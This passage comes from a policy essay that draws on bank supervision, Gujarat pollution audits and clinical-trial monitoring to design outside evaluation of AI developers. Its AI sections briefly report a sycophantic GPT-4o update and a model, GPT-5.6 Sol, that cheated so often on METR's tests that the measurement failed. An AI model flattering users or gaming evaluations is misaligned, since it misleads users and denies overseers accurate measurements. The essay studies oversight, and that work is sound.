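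Many of the recordings concern a deal with Santander, a Spanish bank that had to meet a higher capital requirement. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million. Goldman told the examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012, and it closed that Sunday. Silva called it "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel warned him not to claim powers the regulator didn't have.

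Segarra found a clause in the deal that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. At a meeting, a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners let the matter drop. Afterwards, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Segarra later pointed out that Goldman might have skipped some money-laundering checks, which could have given the team grounds for stronger action, but her colleagues ignored her.

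Dudley defended his staff at a November 2014 hearing, which the Senate Banking Committee published as *Regulatory Capture* (2015). He testified that they had studied the deal in detail and consulted the Bank of Spain, which had no objection. He said they had also made Goldman tell Santander that the New York Fed had not approved the deal, and confirm that Goldman had not implied such approval in other cases. So the New York Fed did eventually follow up on the clause, but whether it should have done more depends partly on what the law allowed, which can't be determined from the recordings.

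Another dispute is better evidence of pressure on an examiner. Segarra had concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change this finding, even after she offered to submit it and accept being overruled. The New York Fed dismissed her the following week.

The New York Fed (2014) rejected Segarra's allegations as unsupported by the facts. It said it had dismissed her purely for her performance, and that senior staff had taken her concern seriously and passed it on. It added that she had no previous experience as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on whether her account was true, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. After the recordings came out, Goldman changed its conflicts policy, which suggests that the policy needed work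 but doesn't prove that her finding was right.

Segarra chose what to record and was in conflict with her employer, so the recordings may not be typical of the New York Fed. But they do show examiners worrying about losing a bank's goodwill, apparently more because of a shared outlook than in hope of reward. The worry was partly misplaced, because the New York Fed had a legal right to information. METR, which has no such right, had better reason for the same worry in 2026.

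At the same hearing, Senator Sherrod Brown raised a case that did involve a job move. He said that a New York Fed examiner had gone to work for Goldman and then received confidential information from a former colleague. In a separate statement, the New York Fed (2014) said that it had alerted law enforcement as soon as it learned that Goldman suspected one of its employees.

### JPMorgan in 2012

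In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Both the OCC and the New York Fed had permanent teams assigned to JPMorgan.

In 2009, a team of experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of the office. The New York Fed never carried it out, according to a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general that National Review quoted from the *Wall Street Journal*. An examination then would have been too early to catch the losing trades, but it might have exposed weak controls.

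The OCC missed more immediate signs. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, found that OCC examiners did not investigate when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office repeatedly broke its own risk limits. They also accepted reports that left out the results of individual portfolios and didn't notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving.

The examiners therefore didn't know about the losses, partly because they hadn't followed up on what they did know. JPMorgan was also to blame for giving them incomplete information. A larger permanent team might not have done better unless somebody had the job of noticing when a report was missing.

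### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's failure involved regulators' inaction more than their ignorance. The table combines figures from GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024) with GAO's earlier account, as summarised in Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Where the dates in GAO's reports differ, the table gives both.

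| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | The bank has 17 open supervisory concerns, including three about liquidity (its ability to pay out cash) and risk management |
| 2019 to 2021 | Its assets grow by 198%, while the median at 19 similar banks grows by 33% |
| Until 2022 | Examiners rate it satisfactory |
| June or August 2022 | Examiners downgrade it |
| July or August 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts work on an informal enforcement action |
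| March 10, 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank, with the enforcement action still unfinished |

GAO reviewed 16 concerns that examiners had raised with the bank from 2018 onwards, and all 16 clearly explained the cause of the problem and what the bank had to correct. Federal Reserve officials said that the bank had three times as many concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. But the examiners probably underestimated how serious the problems were in combination, since they rated the bank satisfactory for so long.

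That rating also delayed action. The Federal Reserve typically took enforcement action only against banks rated 3 or worse. Its examiners were also supposed to consider the number of open concerns, but its procedures did not specify how many were too many. Officials defended this as leaving room for judgment. GAO thought the lack of measurable criteria could have contributed to the delay and recommended adding some.

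The law required action when a bank's capital ran low, but Silicon Valley Bank's trouble began with its deposits and investments. It depended heavily on large uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw when they get nervous, and rising interest rates had reduced the value of its long-term investments. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to write rules by January 2012 for intervening earlier, based on more than capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

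GAO's follow-up report of November 2024, also titled *Bank Supervision*, found that the Federal Reserve had also taken about ten months to issue an informal action against another large institution, which it had downgraded in June 2022. Favouritism towards Silicon Valley Bank is therefore a less likely explanation, since the Federal Reserve seems to have been slow with others too.

The OCC, by contrast, aims to present a bank with a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of starting the examination that revealed the problem. If the Federal Reserve had met that standard, Silicon Valley Bank would have received the action by about January 2023, two months before it failed. That might not have been enough time to save the bank, so supervisors needed to recognize the danger earlier as well as act on it faster.

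Independence would not have fixed these procedures. An AI evaluator and a developer could agree on which findings require a response, who must respond and by when. They would have to do so before seeing the results, while neither knows whom the criteria will inconvenience.

### Evidence from many banks

Individual scandals show that capture can happen, but not how common it is. Agarwal and colleagues compared how state and federal examiners treated the same banks as they took turns examining them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. This is worrying for AI evaluation, which has few fixed measures of risk.

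State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. Of the factors the researchers tested, local unemployment had the largest effect, and a shortage of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

Protecting local jobs is a legitimate aim, so this leniency isn't necessarily capture, but it can still delay action that a bank needs. States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and the failures cost more. A weak economy could cause both lenient supervision and bank failures, so that comparison is only suggestive. Stronger evidence is that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if state examiners had rated it much more leniently than federal examiners had.

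Agarwal and colleagues also found that supervision became significantly more lenient when alternation began in the 1990s. Federal and state regulators had previously both overseen these banks in every period, but after the change the stricter federal examiners came only every other time.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used publicly available CVs to study regulators' job moves. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, perhaps because banks then had more need of people who understood the rules. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, one might expect more of them to leave when enforcement was light. The finding is therefore evidence against widespread deals, but averages can't rule out individual ones. It also suggests a different temptation, to make rules complicated enough that banks need to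 hire former regulators.

Job prospects do seem to influence officials in some fields. GAO cites a 2018 study by Tabakovic and Wollmann, which found that American patent examiners who later joined law firms had granted lower-quality patents to clients of firms in the regions where they ended up working. Patent examiners don't work on applicants' premises, so this kind of capture doesn't depend on a long stay there.

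Together, these studies support worries about shared outlook, local interests and resources in banking more than worries about bribery through job offers. However, shared outlook is harder to measure than job moves, because there is no record of it comparable to a CV.

### How regulators guard against capture

GAO's reviews mostly found weak precautions against capture rather than proven cases of it. In 2019, GAO found that the OCC judged its risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often its examiners rotated. The OCC did not require its teams to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, and it required them to delete drafts of key documents. This would make it hard to find out later whether a manager had softened a finding. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

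The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, was supposed to review the past work of any examiner in charge of a bank who went to work for that bank within 18 months. But in 2020, the Government Accountability Office found that the FDIC had no process for collecting information on where departing staff were going, so it could not reliably tell when a review was due.

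In November 2024, GAO reported on the FDIC's case managers, who oversee the examination of large banks from regional offices. Examiners at two of the four banks where GAO interviewed FDIC staff said case managers had changed or deleted important findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge did not learn that findings had been deleted until seeing the final report. Examiners also described case managers who seemed biased or who held informal, possibly inappropriate meetings with banks.

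GAO recommended that managers formally consult examination teams, and that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers of its largest banks. The FDIC objected to rotation, arguing that case managers were themselves a safeguard against captured examiners and visited banks only occasionally. It also complained that some findings appeared to rest on interviews with individual examiners. GAO had kept those examiners' identities and detailed accounts confidential because some feared retaliation.

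The FDIC's criticism of the evidence was reasonable, since a few anonymous interviews can't show how common the problem is. But working in a regional office doesn't guarantee independence, especially for a case manager who handles all communication with a bank. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (June 2026) reported that the FDIC had adopted the consultation procedure but still did not require case managers to rotate.

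### Rotation and its cost

The Federal Reserve and the OCC generally rotate the leaders of their large-bank teams every five years, and Dudley said in 2014 that the New York Fed moved its examiners after three to five years. Rotation limits how close an examiner can get to a bank's managers and brings in a successor who may question what the previous examiner accepted.

The successor has to learn the bank, though, and may not know why an old problem mattered. GAO estimated that 72% of the concerns the Federal Reserve raised between January 2018 and May 2023 closed within two years; the rest took longer. If examiners raise concerns at an even rate throughout an assignment of R years, and a concern takes t years to fix, where t is less than R, the chance that the examiner leaves before the bank fixes it is t/R. For a two-year problem, that is 40% with five-year assignments and 67% with three-year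 ones.

Good notes and a period of overlap reduce the loss when examiners rotate, but they won't pass on all of an examiner's tacit knowledge. There is little direct evidence of how much supervisors lose through planned rotation. The savings bank regulator's move to Dallas was far more disruptive than replacing one person at a time, and the OCC's office closures suggest that the last few years of a long relationship may add little.

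Staggered rotation therefore seems better than replacing a whole team at once, and five-year terms seem safer than three-year terms where problems take years to fix. AI systems change much faster than banks, so evaluators' technical knowledge becomes outdated sooner, and rotating them more often would probably lose less useful knowledge. But a developer may object if an evaluator who knows its secrets moves straight to a competitor, which leaves fewer places to rotate evaluators to.

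### Other remedies

*Cooling-off periods*, such as the one-year wait for certain senior examiners, make a job offer less valuable as a bribe, but they don't stop examiners from sharing the outlook of the firms they examine. If they are too strict, they also discourage people from becoming examiners. That could be a serious problem in a field as small as AI evaluation, where developers employ many of the people with the right skills.

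Off-site reviewers can check the conclusions of people who work closely with a bank. In 2014, the New York Fed had only 3 of the 16 seats on the central committee that makes the Federal Reserve's most important decisions about the largest banks. But reviewers can weaken findings as well as strengthen them, as Beim found at the New York Fed and GAO found at the FDIC.

A written record of disagreement protects against this. OCC examiners at large banks must now explain in writing why a proposed concern was left out of the final letter to the bank. Segarra offered to submit her finding and be overruled, which would have shown later reviewers what she found and who rejected it. AI evaluation organisations could keep such records without a developer's permission.

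In a *cross-bank examination*, one team looks at the same issue in several banks. The team can compare banks, and its members have less reason to protect any one of them. At JPMorgan, specialists from outside the New York Fed correctly identified an office that needed attention, but the local supervisors did not have to act on their advice. Such a team needs a way to ensure that the work it recommends is done.

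The most drastic proposal was to move examiners out of the banks. In 2013, a group of regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by Jonathan Fiechter, a former official of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, reviewed the OCC. American Banker reported that they recommended moving examiners who worked inside large banks to shared offices, particularly those who had been there for more than five years. The reviewers thought resident examiners could become isolated or too close to management, and that working together would help them compare banks.

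Fiechter acknowledged that the change would be difficult where a large bank had few others nearby, because examiners would have to fly in regularly. The OCC kept resident teams. In 2024, GAO described the OCC's large-bank teams as working either in OCC offices or on site at banks.

The studies of office closures are a reason for caution here, since small banks took more risk after their examiners moved further away. But examiners can work from a shared office near the bank, with full access to its systems, and visit often. This would probably keep most of the benefits of closeness while giving examiners colleagues outside the bank to talk to. It seems a better model for AI evaluators than a permanent desk at the developer, at least where the developer can provide secure remote access.

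### Captured visitors in Gujarat

An auditor who leaves after each job still depends on the client if the client decides whom to hire next time. GAO notes that small banks, which get only periodic examinations, can also influence their examiners, for example through law firms and consultants that offer the examiners jobs. The best evidence of capture among visiting inspectors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

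Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly audit by an outside company. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported the truth about a dirty plant risked losing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

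The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In the group of 233 plants under the new system, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

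The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the improvement, since the auditors' skill and character were the same in both places.

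The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement relative to the normal variation between plants. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

AI evaluators who hope to be invited back face some of the same pressure, even when the companies don't pay them. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove the financial pressure, and having a third party assign them would remove the rest. Repeat measurements would work well for tests with clear answers, such as SecureBio's knowledge tests, but less well for judgments about a company's safety culture.

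More truthful reports might also affect AI developers less than they affected plants in Gujarat. Most of the reduction in pollution there came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator could fine or close them.

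## On-site monitoring of clinical trials

Researchers in medicine have randomly assigned hospitals to more or less inspection and compared the results, whereas economists studying bank supervision had to rely on events they didn't control, such as office closures. The hospital inspectors made short visits, so the experiments compare many visits with few or none and don't test the effect of a permanent presence.

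### What a monitor does

A large trial usually enrols patients at many hospitals, called sites. The sponsor is the company, university or other body responsible for the trial. Staff at each site follow a protocol, a document that sets out who may take part, how to treat them and what to measure.

A monitor visits a site to check that staff are following the protocol. The monitor confirms that patients met the entry criteria and gave consent before they joined, that staff reported serious adverse events (such as an unexpected hospital stay) on time, and that the pharmacy stored and supplied the drug correctly. In *source data verification*, the monitor compares the data the site sent to the sponsor with the patients' medical records.

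According to *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, on-site monitors are the sponsor's staff or representatives. They should have no part in treating the site's trial patients, but they report to the sponsor, which decides what to do about any problem. Monitors are therefore independent of the hospital but not of the sponsor. An AI developer is like the sponsor and the hospital combined, so the nearest equivalent to a monitor is its own compliance staff. Experiments on monitoring are useful evidence about coverage, but they can't show whether outside evaluators would stay independent.

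In *central monitoring*, the sponsor's staff analyse the data from all sites without visiting them. Statisticians look for missing values, outliers, and measurements that vary suspiciously little, which can be a sign that someone made them up. They can compare all the sites at once, whenever new data arrive. Most trials combine central monitoring with site visits. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of British academic trial units in which 36 of 37 used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement visits. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* points out that visits also let monitors train staff, build rapport and see the facilities.

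### Extensive or risk-adapted visits

ADAMON, a study run from Germany, tested whether extensive monitoring was worth the effort (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). The researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the 104 sites with extensive monitoring, monitors checked all the data for every patient and visited as often as this required, at least once a year.

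At the other 109 sites, the amount of checking depended on the trial's risk. In low-risk trials, a monitor visited each site once, checked consent for everyone recruited so far, and verified other key data for at least a fifth of them. In intermediate-risk trials, sites with noticeable problems generally got at least three visits a year and other sites at least one. The monitor also checked every item of data for one patient, in case staff were making the same mistake with everyone.

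Auditors later examined the records of 1,618 patients at 156 sites without knowing which strategy each site had received. Each trial had its own audit manual, which defined the major faults to look for, and the auditors counted only faults that nobody had corrected.

The auditors found at least one major fault in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a fault under risk-adapted monitoring were 0.96 times the odds under extensive monitoring (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). If half of patients had faults under extensive monitoring, the upper limit of that interval would correspond to 58% under risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring might therefore spare at most about 8 patients in 100 from an uncorrected fault, and quite possibly none. Extensive monitoring took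 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site.

Many of the faults were fairly minor. Most of the consent faults concerned the date beside a patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial unknowingly. Other faults came from treatment rules that were too complicated to follow reliably, and more visits would not have fixed these. Faults were no less common among patients who joined later, so the visits don't seem to have taught staff to avoid mistakes.

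Visits did help staff correct mistakes. When monitors found a consent fault, staff had usually corrected it by the time of the audit. Extensive monitoring may also have improved safety reporting. At extensively monitored sites, 18% of the serious adverse events that staff had failed to report on time were still unreported, compared with 31% at the other sites. This is one comparison among many and could be due to chance, but it matters more than a misdated signature because it concerns patients' safety.

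Brosteanu and colleagues also saw signs that some sponsors had responded weakly to monitors' reports and left systematic problems uncorrected. Similarly, bank supervisors knew about problems that remained uncorrected.

A similar French study, OPTIMON, gave weaker support for reducing visits. A review led by Klatte for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane reports its results for 759 participants at 68 sites. Under risk-based monitoring, 40% of participants had an uncorrected major fault, compared with 34% under full on-site monitoring. The results were too uncertain to rule out a disadvantage larger than the researchers had agreed to accept. Violations of the entry criteria affected 12% of participants under risk-based monitoring and 6% under full monitoring. Consent faults were less common under risk-based monitoring (7% against 10%), perhaps because staff checked the signatures remotely.

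Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, combined the French and German results. The risk of an uncorrected fault was 3% higher under risk-based monitoring (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane was moderately certain that risk-based monitoring was no worse, but the upper end of the interval would mean a third more patients with faults, so it could still be worse.

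### Yearly visits or none

START was an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 99 START sites to yearly monitoring visits and 97 to no visits. All the sites had central monitoring, and their own staff checked records twice a year.

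Monitoring found problems with 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others (odds ratio 1.7, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). The clearest difference was in participants who did not meet the entry criteria, with 12 at the visited sites and 1 at the others.

The yearly visits therefore found more problems, but START can't show whether they reduced the number that remained, because nobody searched both groups of sites equally hard afterwards, as auditors did in ADAMON. The unvisited sites may have had just as many problems that nobody noticed. Site staff also found some of the problems at visited sites themselves. Klatte notes that they were the first to identify 38% of the entry violations.

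The extra findings did not threaten the trial's conclusions. Monitors found no fraud, and follow-up of the consent problems found no participants without proper consent. However, neither group of sites had any known fraud, so the study can't show how well visits would detect it.

The 469 visits cost just over $2 million, or about $4,300 each. If the visited sites had had the same rate of findings as the others, monitors would have found problems with about 55 fewer participants. Each additional participant with a problem therefore cost about $37,000 to find. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had limited value for START.

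Monitoring can look much cheaper when researchers count every finding. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* gives a cost of $166 per finding across 43 studies. But that figure includes administrative errors and anything a cheaper check would also have caught, so the START calculation is a better guide to what the visits added.

### Visits prompted by warning signs

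If sponsors could tell remotely which sites had problems, they could visit only those. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) describes TEMPER, a study that tested this idea in three large cancer trials. The trial teams scored sites on 10 to 17 warning signs, or triggers, such as missing forms, slow answers to questions about data, and departures from the protocol. Staff could also record a "general concern" about a site.

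The researchers arranged 42 pairs of visits. Each pair consisted of a visit to a high-scoring site and a visit to a low-scoring site that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for a similar time. The table gives the percentage of visits that found at least one serious problem the trial team didn't already know about. "Re-consent" means asking patients to sign again, usually because of new safety information.

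| New problem found | Triggered visits | Untriggered visits | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical problem | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| The same, excluding re-consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
| The same, excluding all consent problems | 69% | 45% | 24 (3 to 44) |
| Any critical problem | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

On the main measure, the triggers hardly distinguished the two groups. They did better when the researchers left out re-consent, a comparison that an independent committee had recommended before the first analysis. Even then, monitors found a serious problem at most of the untriggered visits, so a sponsor that relied on these triggers would have missed many serious problems. As in START, though, none of the problems undermined the trials' results.

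Only three warning signs were even modestly linked to what visitors found: slow answers to data questions, departures from the protocol, and the staff's general concern. The link with staff concern suggests that people who deal with a site may notice problems that their formal measures miss. But with so many triggers and outcomes, some of these links could be due to chance.

A smaller study found the opposite. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015) describes a large international trial in which statisticians flagged sites with unusual data. According to Klatte, visitors found major or critical problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites, but at only 2 of 9 other sites that regional staff had picked as potentially problematic even though their data looked normal. The statisticians' method identified problem sites better than the staff's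 local knowledge did in this trial, although 21 sites are too few to settle which is generally better. When Cochrane combined this study with TEMPER, the estimate favoured targeted visits but did not rule out that they were worse.

### The current rule

The 1996 international guideline on good clinical practice said that "in general there is a need for on-site monitoring", but a 2016 revision encouraged sponsors to adjust monitoring to risk. The latest revision, E6(R3), gives them more freedom. Its main provisions came into effect in the European Union on July 23, 2025, and an annex covering newer kinds of trial takes effect on January 15, 2027.

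Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), sponsors should identify what could harm participants or make the results unreliable, and choose the type and amount of monitoring accordingly. They should adjust how often they monitor as they learn more. Monitors may work remotely and check samples of the data. Central monitoring can reduce the need for site visits or "be used on its own".

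The last option goes further than the German evidence, since Brosteanu and colleagues say they did not show that visits could safely stop. START supports it more directly, but only for a trial in which sites also checked themselves. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, is also favourable, citing evidence that central statistical monitoring improves several measures of data quality.

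A sponsor could use this freedom to play down risks and save money, but the guideline includes some protections. Sponsors should explain their choice of methods in a written plan, and tell the regulator or an ethics committee about serious violations. Sites should agree to give monitors, auditors and regulators direct access to patient records. If a site keeps breaking the rules, the sponsor should consider removing it from the trial.

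### How far this applies to AI

Fewer visits work reasonably well in trials because every site reports the same data and the protocol defines most faults in advance. Some AI evaluation is similar. SecureBio's biology questions have known answers, and an evaluator could check from records whether a developer tested each model before using it internally. For work like this, regular data reporting and occasional spot checks might be nearly as good as a permanent team, and much cheaper.

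Several of the worst surprises in AI were problems no one had planned to check for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed because the model cheated so often. To find unfamiliar problems, an evaluator needs to follow up odd results and ask staff about them, which is easier with lasting access. The trials comparing monitoring strategies mostly counted known types of fault, so they would not have measured this benefit of lasting access well.

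Central monitoring also depends on having many comparable sites. Each of the cancer trials in TEMPER had more than 100 sites, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and they don't keep records in a common format. Within one developer, however, thousands of AI agents may produce similar transcripts. Evaluators could use statistics to find unusual transcripts and read a few random ones in full to catch problems that the statistics missed. But they would need the complete set of transcripts, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked on their first two visits to OpenAI.

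The level of risk may be the most important difference. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials because its risk-adapted strategy would have required almost as much monitoring of them as the extensive strategy. If developers use their most capable models internally with broad permissions, the principle of monitoring in proportion to risk supports more scrutiny, even though it reduced visits to low-risk trials.

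Developers and evaluators could test more directly whether frequent review helps by copying ADAMON's design. They could randomly assign similar internal projects to monthly or quarterly review, then have a separate team look for remaining problems without knowing each project's schedule.

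## Committees that watch trial data as it arrives

The monitors who visit hospitals shouldn't know which patients are getting the new drug, so they may have no way to tell whether it is causing heart attacks in patients who were already prone to them. A data monitoring committee can detect this because it compares the treatment groups while the trial is still running.

In 1967, an outside advisory group proposed formal committees of this kind to the US National Heart Institute. The group saw that someone had to watch the results as they accumulated to protect the patients, and that the people who designed and ran a trial would struggle to judge its results objectively.

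### How a committee works

The US Food and Drug Administration describes current practice in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). This guidance, still listed as a draft, will replace a 2006 version. It strongly recommends a committee when participants risk death or serious illness, but US rules require one only for some emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent.

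The University of Washington's course slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) describe a typical committee as three to nine outside experts, mostly doctors, with one or two statisticians and an ethicist, who meet once or twice a year. Under the FDA draft, members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their pay for serving, no ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

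The committee works under a written charter, which should be in place before anyone looks at the results and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will get, who may attend and what it may recommend.

For each *interim look*, an independent statistician prepares the results by treatment group. The sponsor's staff can join an open session on topics such as recruitment and missing data. They then leave, and the committee discusses how the groups compare in a closed session. Afterwards it recommends that the sponsor continue the trial, change it (for example, by lowering the dose or warning participants of a new risk) or stop it.

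The sponsor normally stays *blinded*, meaning it doesn't know which group is doing better, because it might otherwise change the trial in ways that favoured its product. As a result, the committee knows more than the sponsor about the most important question, which is unusual for an outside overseer. Bank examiners and AI evaluators mostly see information that the company they oversee already has.

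### Why repeated looks need rules

A result is significant at the 5% level if an ineffective drug would produce a difference that large in at most 5% of trials. That figure assumes a single test. A committee that tests the data repeatedly is more likely to get a false alarm. The figures below, from the University of Washington slides, assume that the drug has no effect.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, data accumulating | Chance of a false alarm, separate data each time |
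|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

If each look used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm in k looks would be 1 − 0.95^k. The risk grows more slowly in a trial because each look reuses the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

The simplest remedy is to apply a stricter significance threshold each time the data are analysed. According to the James Lind Library, Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten analyses keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. But this makes the final test much stricter, so the trial needs more patients to detect a real benefit.

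The O'Brien-Fleming rule avoids most of that cost by demanding overwhelming evidence early on and nearly ordinary evidence at the end. It uses a z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the drug has no effect, a single z-score lies beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other 5% of the time. For equally spaced looks, the rule is:

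boundary at look i = a / √i

The constant a depends on the number of looks and keeps the overall false-alarm risk at 5%. For five looks, a is 4.562.

| Look | Share of the data | Calculation | Boundary | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 / √1 | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 4.562 / √2 | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.562 / √3 | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 4.562 / √4 | 2.281 | 2.3% |
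| 5 | 100% | 4.562 / √5 | 2.040 | 4.1% |

Suppose z is 2.5 at the second look. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is well below 3.226, so the trial continues. The same z-score at the fourth look would cross the boundary.

The square root makes the rule equivalent to a fixed target for the running total of the difference between the groups. A drug can reach that target with a fifth of the data only if it is doing extremely well or extremely badly.

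The final boundary of 2.040 is only slightly above the usual 1.96, so looking early adds little to the sample size needed. When *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* applied the rule to experiments comparing two versions of something, one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519.

A committee can space its looks unevenly by using a *spending function*, which fixes in advance how much of the 5% risk the committee may use up by the time a given share of the data is in. In a trial planned to end after 200 deaths, with looks after 58, 110 and 200, this gives boundaries of about 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

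### What carries over to repeated AI tests

The O'Brien-Fleming rule assumes that every look adds data about the same thing. A drug stays the same between looks, but a developer may have retrained its model or given it new tools. If evaluators pooled results from January and March, they would be measuring an average of two systems, which could hide a sudden deterioration in March. The strict early boundary also makes sense only because more data are coming, and evaluators will get no more data on a version that the developer has replaced.

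The rule does suit an evaluator who tests one fixed checkpoint in batches, or who counts incidents involving a model that its developer leaves unchanged for months. Even then, the evaluator might want a boundary for danger that takes less evidence to cross. Medical committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

An evaluator who collects fresh data on each new version is closer to the right-hand column of the false-alarm table. Weekly tests at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) deals with tests with no planned last look, and one of its methods divides the permitted false-alarm risk by a geometric series. If the first look gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets only 0.005%. By then the test would miss all but very large changes, so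 this method is a poor choice for a permanent evaluator.

A more practical approach would be to repeat any alarming test immediately on fresh data and report a finding only if the result recurs. If the two results are independent, the false-alarm risk falls to 0.25% a week, or about 12% a year. But evaluators would miss more real changes, because a test that detects a given change 80% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

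The practice of choosing the important measures in advance applies fully to AI evaluation, because an evaluator who runs fifty tests on each version and reports the worst score will nearly always have something alarming to report. But these rules protect only against errors due to chance. A stopping boundary would not have fixed METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the model spoiled by cheating.

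### The hormone trial stopped in 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, an American government research programme, tested whether hormones could prevent heart disease in women after menopause. In one of its trials, 16,608 women took either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) explains how the trial's monitoring committee came to stop it. The paper is an insiders' account by the trial's statisticians and officials of its sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

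The statisticians invented possible results and asked members of the committee (often called a data and safety monitoring board in the US) whether they would stop the trial in each case. They then wrote rules to match the members' judgments. AI developers and evaluators could use the same exercise to agree in advance on how a company should respond to findings.

The board would look at the data twice a year, using O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. It would consider stopping for harm only if the result for a particular disease crossed its boundary and a "global index" also pointed towards harm. The index counted each woman's first serious event, such as a stroke, a heart attack, a hip fracture or one of several cancers. Requiring both made it harder to stop the trial over one disease if the hormones were preventing others.

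In April 2002, the statisticians analysed the data collected up to February 28. Negative z-scores mean that the hormone group did worse.

| Outcome | Women affected, hormones (of 8,506) | Women affected, placebo (of 8,102) | z | Boundary for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −1.00 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
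| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.25 |

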